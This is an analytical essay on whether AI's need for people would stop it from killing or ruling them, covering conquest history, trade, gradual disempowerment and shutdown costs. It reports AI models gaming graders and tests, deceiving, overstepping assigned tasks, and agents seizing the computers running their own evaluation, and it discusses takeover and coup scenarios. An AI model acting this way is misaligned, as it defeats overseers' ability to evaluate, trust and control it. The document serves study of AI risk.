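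OpenAI wanted a persistent model and got one that also overstepped, so even a leading developer doesn't fully control what its training produces. But the model went too far while doing its assigned work, and no public evidence shows that it wanted power or had a goal of its own. Outsiders also can't judge how serious the problem was. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name. The decision supports Pinker's belief that engineers would test a system before trusting it.

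Other results suggest that developers can do much better. The startup Gray Swan measured how often models cheated in 25 scenarios to get a high score. Rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that OpenAI released instead, to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. In the shutdown scenarios, Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7% after researchers trained it on texts that explained the reasons for its intended values. After OpenAI added a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and concern for people, a model improved on 44 of 53 tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training*.

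A low rate of cheating may mean that a model has better goals, or that it is better at recognising a test. Højmark and colleagues saw some models identify a conflict between the grader and users as a trap and favour the users for that reason.

An Anthropic experiment shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being graded. Researchers trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it learned to cheat on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It did these things to get a high score only when researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

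### People can supply bad goals too

Even if training gave AI exactly the goals its developers chose, it could be dangerous, because terrorists and criminals can give it harmful goals, as the cases of misuse show. In 2023 someone told an agent built on GPT-4 to destroy humanity. The agent searched the web for nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter but got no further, because it was not very capable.

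Respectable goals can also be dangerous. A government might tell an AI to make sure its army never loses a war, which amounts to an order to seek power. When setting out the argument she criticises, Grace gives the example of an AI that has to maximise a company's revenue. The AI might serve its owners well for a while, then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that harm everyone else. Such an AI would depend on people for its goal only in that someone once gave it one.

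### Purpose, data and novelty

Many goals don't require people to be there. An AI whose goal was to help people or earn their approval would lose its purpose if they disappeared, but a program that calculates the digits of pi keeps running after its owner loses interest. A model whose goal is a high score may need only the grader, which is itself a program. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model might try to seize control of the scoring.

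Data is a stronger reason for AI to need people today, since language models learn mostly from human writing. Models trained repeatedly on only their own text tend to get worse. But AI has other sources of data. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Proof checkers can test new mathematics automatically, and robots could collect measurements. People would remain the best source of information about people, but that information would matter to an AI only if its goals involved them.

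A small experiment hints at what could happen to an AI's goals without human judgement. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a model 60 times, letting it choose its own rewards without any criteria. Every run ended differently. Some models claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and another praised its own answers as complete and gave them full marks. The models kept acting without human standards, but drifted in unpredictable directions. However, the model was tiny compared with current models, and Zhong calls the work a toy project.

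An AI might still value people for their new ideas. That would be a reason to keep some people, but not necessarily billions, and it would not be a reason to leave them in charge.

### Long-term goals and the need for people

How much this protects people depends on how far ahead an AI looks. An AI with long-term goals has a reason to protect whatever sustains it, which is why Heninger thinks killing everyone would be suicide for the AI. But it also has the most reason to seek power, because money and influence gained now can serve its goals for years. An AI without long-term goals has less reason to seek power. Grace points out that a player who cares only about the current timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to get better at chess.

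These two facts can't both be reassuring. AI's future need for people restrains it only if it has long-term goals, and those goals give it a motive to gain control. An AI with only short-term goals lacks that motive, but its future need for people doesn't restrain it.

An AI with misaligned short-term goals could escape both restraints. Let H be how far ahead the AI cares about outcomes, A how long a harmful action takes to benefit the AI, and T how long the AI could keep running afterwards.

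| How far ahead the AI cares | Does the action help it? | Does the later loss of power or repairs deter it? |
|---|---|---|
| H is shorter than A | No | No |
| H is between A and T | Yes | No |
| H is longer than T | Yes, unless the later loss is greater | Yes |

The middle row is the dangerous case. Hardly any attack that killed everyone would fall into it today, because the grid would probably fail within a day and it is difficult to see what an AI could gain so quickly. An AI with its own solar power might run for years, so the row would cover many more such attacks. Dependence on people offers almost no protection against smaller crimes. Breaking into another company's computers, for example, can benefit an AI within hours without cutting off its power.

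The Hugging Face attack shows how far AIs can go in pursuing a short-term goal. Christiano (2026), in the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, notes that OpenAI's agents took over the group of computers running their own test. Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. A long-term goal might supply that ambition. Christiano's personal judgement is that a large group of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

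An AI's short-term goals may also become longer-term. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as a model that wants a high score on its current task, and warns that similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A model has little time to benefit from power during an hour-long task, but companies are giving agents longer and longer projects. Apollo Research, quoted by thezvi in *Misaligned!*, also found that in one or two of every thousand runs, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 looked beyond its task and reasoned about how its actions might train its future self.

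Grace doubts that companies have much reason to train AI with very long-term goals, since people rarely plan a century ahead. But a five-year horizon, which is ordinary for a business plan, would be long enough to make power worth having. An AI with its own electricity supply could probably keep running that long on its existing chips, so its need for people might not deter it from seeking power.

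## Whether needing people would stop AI from ruling them

An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive but may have no reason to let them decide anything. Kings, slave owners and colonial governments all needed the people they ruled, who grew their food, paid their taxes and served in their armies. An AI would therefore need much less capability to take control than to kill everyone. People could keep staffing power stations and chip factories while AI systems decided what the electricity and chips were for.

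### When need gives people power

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers went on strike across Germany, stopping the trains and cutting off Berlin's electricity and water, and many senior officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders. He gave up after four days. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, were at least as necessary to their rulers, since they grew the sugar and coffee that made Saint-Domingue France's richest colony. They outnumbered the white colonists by more than ten to one, yet France kept them enslaved for about a century before a revolt that began in 1791 succeeded.

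Need seems to give people power over a ruler under three conditions:

- They can refuse together, because one worker who stops alone changes little and may pay dearly for it.
- They know whom they are serving, as Berlin's officials knew which orders came from Kapp.
- The ruler cannot replace them one by one.

Essential, highly skilled workers do not always meet the last condition. In 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who stayed at work kept much of the traffic moving.

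People meet all three conditions fairly well with today's AI. They know which companies run it, and those companies' staff could switch it off. People would be weaker if an AI already controlled large companies or a government. It could read workers' messages about organising a strike, and pass its orders through human managers so that staff thought they had an ordinary employer.

AI could also make workers easier to replace. In their *Asterisk* conversation, Cotra and Lee discussed AIs that depend on unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces, so that the AI can see what they see and tell them what to do. Lee thinks this would be possible with willing people, but doubts that they would put up with it. Some warehouse workers already wear headsets that direct them from shelf to shelf, though taking instructions for a shift is very different from accepting a ruler. AI would still need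 human labour, but if it supplied the expertise, almost any healthy adult could replace a worker who refused.

A refusal also hurts the people who refuse. If every grid operator walked out, most AI would probably stop within days, but so would water pumps and hospitals. Disconnecting only the data centres would harm people much less, provided their water and hospitals did not rely on AI. When two sides need each other, the one that can hold out longer has the advantage. An AI with solar panels and a few working servers might hold out longer than a city without water.

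### Why the number of people needed matters

Lee thinks AI could need tens of millions of people or more, while Cotra can imagine it managing with thousands. The more people an AI needs, the harder it would be to control them. If it paid each worker $1 million a year to cooperate, five thousand workers would cost $5 billion, which a large company could afford. Fifty million would cost $50 trillion, or roughly 40% of what the world economy produces in a year. Watching or threatening people also becomes harder as their number grows and they spread across more countries.

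However, a small group can agree on a common demand more easily than a large one. If an AI has 1,000 jobs to fill and 1,500 people who can do them, it can still fill every job after 500 people refuse. If only 1,000 people can do them, every refusal leaves a job undone. If only a few hundred specialists could repair a chipmaking machine, they might have more power than millions of labourers, and an AI would have good reason to learn the specialists' skills first.

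Even a strong bargaining position protects only the people who have it. If AI needed 50 million workers, more than 99% of humanity would depend on those workers to bargain for them, and the workers might bargain only for themselves.

That position may also be temporary. An AI that expected robots to replace people in ten years could agree to generous terms and break them once it no longer needed anyone. Britain ruled India for almost two centuries while relying on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, and its rule ended partly because mass movements led Indians to stop cooperating. Indians had decades to build those movements because Britain never stopped needing their labour and taxes. People who wanted to resist AI would have to organise before it stopped needing them.

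### Small groups that took control of large populations

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men, although an army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Around the same time as Cortés, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque was seizing ports around the Indian Ocean.

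Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* treats these conquests as evidence about AI. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and was heavily outnumbered, yet according to the essay, by 1513 he had completed a plan to close the region's trade to rivals. This overstates his success, since he failed to capture Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. He held ports but never governed the Indian interior. Still, his career suggests that someone who controls a few essential places can have power over many people without governing them, and an AI that controlled payment systems or cloud computing might have similar power.

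In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that conquerors don't have to be stronger than everyone else combined, because they can recruit some of their opponents against the others, as Cortés did with his local allies. An AI takeover might likewise begin as a conflict between groups of people, one of which has better AI advisers and gradually comes to depend on them for every important decision.

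The history of the conquistadors can support opposite conclusions about how large a lead an attacker needs. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage that likens a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors, to show how overwhelming the country's advantage might be. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors' technology was better than their opponents' but far from godlike, and credits much of their success to their experience of conquest and skill at diplomacy.

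The main objection is that the conquests owed much to disease. The smallpox that weakened the Aztecs had probably also reached the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived, and a war over the succession had just ended there. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, and he kept his overall opinion after reading several history books. Arithmetic also gives him some support, since invaders outnumbered 10,000 to one would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one if an epidemic destroyed nine tenths of a society's strength. But armies need commanders, supplies and messengers, and a society that has lost most of them may be far weaker than a count of survivors suggests.

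The comparison with AI also calls for caution because the conquistadors could not be switched off, and Spain could send more of them. Their opponents had never met such invaders, whereas people have discussed AI takeover for decades. Societies that recognise a threat can respond to it, as Japan did after American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. It rebuilt its army and industry on Western lines and was never colonised. Three famous victories are also weak evidence of how often small forces succeed, because people remember few of the expeditions that failed.

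Still, the cases are fairly good evidence that being needed does not protect people from conquest. The Spaniards did not have enough people to work the mines and farms they wanted, so they forced indigenous people to do it. Needing labour gave them a reason to rule, and it did not make them careful with workers' lives. An AI that needed miners and technicians might have a similar reason to seek control, because it would lose workers it depended on if they left or chose another employer.

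### Whether trade would support people

A more peaceful version of the dependence argument is that AI would trade with people even if it was better than them at everything. Its basis is comparative advantage, the principle that two sides can gain if each specialises in the work at which it gives up least. Suppose that a machine and a person can each spend a day on either of two jobs:

| | Reports written in a day | Rooms cleaned in a day |
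|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 4 |

The machine is better at both jobs. But it could write five reports in the time it takes to clean one room, while the person could write only a quarter of a report in the time they take to clean one. Both therefore gain if they trade one report for one room. The person can clean four rooms and receive four reports in the time they would have taken to write one. The machine spends 4% of its day writing those four reports and avoids cleaning that would have taken 20%.

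This proves that some exchange would benefit both sides, but not that the person could live on what they earned. Suppose that companies can build as many machines as they like, and that a machine can do a person's day of work for $2. No employer would then pay a person more than $2 for that work, so a person who needs $10 a day for food and shelter would be at least $8 short.

As long as machines are scarce, wages could stay much higher. If a machine could earn $500 a day designing medicines, its owner would lose that $500 by having it clean rooms, and might pay a person $100 to clean them instead. Chips and robots are scarce now, so human-level AI might at first raise pay for the work it leaves to people. The danger comes later, when factories have made enough machines for the less valuable jobs too. Some customers may always prefer a human nurse or musician, but human customers would need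 an income to pay for one.

People could get that income by owning machines or shares in companies that own them. A family with one machine that earned $50 a day would not need wages. But many people own almost nothing, and owners would depend on courts and police to protect their property. If AI systems ran the courts and police, people's shares would be worth only as much as those systems allowed.

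The trade argument assumes secure property, because someone who can take a thing without a fight doesn't need to buy it. European settlers in North America traded metal tools for furs, and both sides gained. The settlers also took the land when they became strong enough. Comparative advantage still existed, but the land was worth more to them than continued trade.

### Reasons AI might leave people alone

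People would be cheap to support in a much richer world. At $10 a day each, 8.2 billion people would cost

8.2 billion × $10 × 365 ≈ $30 trillion a year,

which is about a quarter of the world economy's present output. If automation made output 100 times as large, the cost would be about a quarter of 1%. The developments that made human labour unnecessary would therefore also make it much easier to look after everyone.

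An AI would need a reason to spare people even if doing so took few resources, but a weak reason might be enough. The AI might care slightly about people, want to keep a promise, or suspect that its developers were testing it. Fighting people would also have drawbacks, including damage to the power stations and factories it needed. An AI that wanted every possible resource for some other purpose would still object to giving up even a quarter of 1% of them. The share needed to spare people would also be much larger early on, before the economy had grown.

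AIs might also have their own reasons to respect property. If there were many of them with different goals, they would need rules for trading with one another, and an AI that saw others rob people might fear that it was next. This would give AIs a sensible reason not to rob people, but it wouldn't guarantee that they won't, since governments have often seized a minority's property while protecting everyone else's.

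Gaining power is also different from taking it from someone else. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales points out that even if AI systems might seize vast power, it takes a further argument to show that people would lose theirs. AIs might, for instance, run most industry in space and leave countries on Earth to govern themselves. Such a division is easier to imagine for space than for an army, which cannot obey both an AI and a parliament when they disagree.

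All these replies give better reasons to think people might survive than to think they would stay in charge. Someone could live comfortably on an allowance and still be disempowered, because they have no say over the law that provides it.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose their influence without any AI trying to take it. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this process gradual disempowerment. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to write songs and pass on beliefs. If AI did these things more cheaply, institutions would lose one of their main reasons to serve people.

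The change could start when a company replaced its accountants with AI because a competitor had. If enough companies did the same, wages would fall and governments would get more of their revenue from AI companies. Governments would then have more reason to please those companies and less to please voters. Officials might let AI draft laws because the drafts were good, while people got more of their news and entertainment from AI. Each change would make the others easier. The AI systems would only have to do each job well enough at a lower price, without being superhuman or wanting power.

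Some history supports this idea. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after depending on millions of soldiers and factory workers during four years of war. Other causes mattered too, including decades of campaigning, but a government finds it harder to ignore people whose work it needs to win a war.

*Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI, compares a future government funded by AI to "rentier states" such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money makes the state less dependent on its citizens' labour. The paper adds that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on jobs and services for citizens but give them little political power. These two countries are therefore better examples of people living comfortably with little power than of poverty. Norway is also rich in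 oil but remains a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found oil.

*Position* recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. The timing makes sense, but a tax cannot solve the whole problem, because a government funded by it would need its citizens' work even less. Citizens would also need a lasting way to control how the government spent the money.

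### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Critics think people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one, society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Both accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as job losses that weaken workers politically, but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as workers responding to job losses by forming a movement and electing a government that restricts AI. Jedlička borrows a historian's image in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

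This is a serious gap in the theory. Bills in the US Congress to ban superintelligence or require a way to shut down advanced models suggest that opposition has begun. But opposition can fail or make matters worse. Jedlička expects people's anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before such AI exists. A government frightened by that conflict, or by a rival country, might automate its police and army sooner.

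Britain's government still acts in the king's name, but he no longer decides what it does. Voters could keep a similar formal authority after AI systems took over the real decisions. However, British kings did not lose their power through convenience alone. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and James II fled the country. If losing power usually involves an open struggle, people should notice it happening and have a chance to resist.

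*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. People can be selfish and incompetent, and AI that cared about their interests might make better decisions and even give them more effective control over their circumstances. It also suggests that people could deal with any problems this caused as they appeared. By contrast, once an AI takeover or a coup was visible, it might be too late to stop, and the AIs or people behind it would resist.

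Delegation can increase someone's control, as it does for a patient who chooses a good surgeon, but that patient can still refuse the operation or find someone else. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people could keep formal authority but no longer have effective influence, if they had permanently lost any realistic way to restore it. So people can wait for problems to appear only if they will still have the skills, information and political power to correct them.

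It also matters whom an AI serves. A tax ministry's AI might do what the ministry wants without serving the public, just as a loyal official can serve a bad government.

### Seizing power without soldiers and officials

Kapp failed because he needed officials and workers who would not help him. The August 1991 coup by hardline Soviet leaders failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. A person who controlled enough capable AI might not need such people. AI could write orders, run ministries, track opponents and operate weapons, and it would fire on a crowd if ordered to, unless it had been trained to refuse.

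Surveillance shows how much labour AI could save. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, about one for every 175 people, and a large network of informers. Much of their work was reading letters, listening to calls and writing reports, which language models can do at very low cost. With these models, a small group could watch a whole country without persuading tens of thousands of people to help.

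Human-level AI might be enough for such a coup, since it would only have to replace officials and soldiers of ordinary ability. But the plotters would still need to control the AI, and for now they would also need people to maintain its weapons and power supply. Plotters inside a government or a leading AI company would have the best chance. Requiring several independent people to approve important military orders, and training AI to refuse illegal ones, would restore part of the check that reluctant soldiers now provide.

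A coup carried out with AI's help could leave either the plotters or the AI in power. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post, remarks that if AIs helped someone seize power and then handed it over, this would be evidence that they did what they were told. But the reader also thinks a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it. The people they removed for fear of disobedience might otherwise have stopped the AI.

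For most people, the two outcomes might feel similar at first, but they would differ in how likely they were to last. Many dictatorships weaken when the dictator dies and his supporters quarrel, but an AI police force could go on enforcing a founder's orders after the founder's death.

### The cost of switching AI off

People also come to need AI, which weakens their most obvious defence, switching it off. Today they could switch off every AI model in the world and food would still reach the shops, though the disruption would be costly. The damage would be far worse if AI ran hospitals, power grids and deliveries, and nobody remembered how to run them without it.

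A simple calculation shows how reliance affects the decision. Let K be the cost of a shutdown, L the loss if a dangerous AI stays on, and q the chance that the AI really is dangerous. If a shutdown would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when

q > K / L.

Suppose a dangerous AI would do 1,000 units of harm unless people shut it down. If the shutdown itself would do 1 unit of harm, it is justified when the chance that the AI is dangerous exceeds 0.1%. If society relies on AI so heavily that a shutdown would do 100 units of harm, the chance has to exceed 10%. The threshold is a hundred times higher, even though the AI is no safer. People may also disagree about the evidence of danger, especially if they rely on AI to interpret it.

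The AI Kill Switch Act would keep a shutdown technically possible, but hospitals and power companies would still need other ways to work during one, such as simpler software, models from another developer or staff who had kept practising the old procedures. They could also reduce the disruption by switching off one system at a time, provided the others did not depend on it. A second AI model would help if the first had a fault, but less so if both had the same weakness.

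A dangerous AI could benefit from this protection without threatening anyone, by doing useful work until people would no longer consider turning it off. The protection covers people too only as long as AI needs them, and companies are trying to reduce that need while increasing people's need for AI.

### A model of how people and AI would depend on each other

Lo and Zhao (2026) model this relationship mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Families of AI systems compete to make more copies of themselves, and each divides its effort between copying and helping people. Helping people uses a share c of the resources that an AI could otherwise spend on copies. In each round of training and deployment, a shared failure hits the whole family with probability p. People can then repair the systems that have helped them, so helping people acts as a kind of insurance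 against these failures.

If people can tell perfectly which systems have helped them, and repair is the only reward they offer, competition favours spending a share f of AI activity on helping people, where

f = p/c − (1 − p)a.

Here a is the AI's ability to repair itself divided by people's ability to repair it, and f is set to zero if the formula gives a negative number. With p at 2% and c at 10%, an AI that cannot repair itself at all spends 20% of its activity on people. That share falls to zero once a reaches about 0.2, so in this example the incentive to help people disappears long before the AI is self-sufficient.

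People also have to reward the right systems. If they repair helpful and selfish AI equally, competition never favours the helpful systems. But checking how AI behaves takes work, and people who don't do it may still benefit from others' checking. Lo and Zhao find that if everyone shares the benefits equally, eventually no one checks. Striking workers have the same problem, since those who stay at work may also get the better pay that the strikers win.

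The model partly supports the dependence argument on extinction. If AI cannot repair itself, a shrinking human population repairs less of it, AI becomes less harmful as it declines, and the number of people never falls to zero. But AI may still give people too little help to prevent long periods of decline. When Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking numbers, AI without self-repair helped people enough to sustain human growth in only 2.4% of them. Larger everyday rewards for helpful systems raised that figure to 36%. These results are not forecasts, because Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration.

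An appendix asks how much independence from AI people would keep. Let c_H be the share of their reproduction that people give up by staying able to manage without AI, and p_H the chance, in each human generation, of an AI failure that only independent people come through. Competition then favours an independent share of

f_H = p_H / c_H,

up to a maximum of 100%. In the paper's example, c_H is 30%, and at least 40% of human activity must be independent for people to punish selfish AI strongly enough. With one AI generation a year and 25 years to a human generation, the formula gives these results:

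| Chance of an AI failure each year | Chance in a human generation | Independent share | Enough to control AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 74% | Yes |
| 0.2% | 4.9% | 16% | No |
| 0.05% | 1.2% | 4% | No |

More reliable AI therefore gives people less reason to pay for a way to manage without it, which leaves them less able to control it. Nobody has to decide to give up control. Lo and Zhao compare this to gradual disempowerment, although in their model people keep a little independence as long as there is some risk that the AI will fail.

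The model's details are unrealistic. It treats reliance on AI as an inherited trait and assumes that people who rely on it have no children after a failure. Selection among people would also take many generations, while a hospital can abandon its paper records in a year. But businesses face a similar choice over a much shorter time. A delivery company that pays staff to practise without AI has higher costs than its rivals in every year without a failure, and it may go bankrupt before a failure makes that practice useful.

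Lo and Zhao conclude that people may need institutions to preserve more independence than individuals would choose for themselves. Aviation already has rules that do this. Airlines have to train pilots to handle autopilot failures, even though the autopilot works on almost every flight, and no airline can save money by skipping the training.
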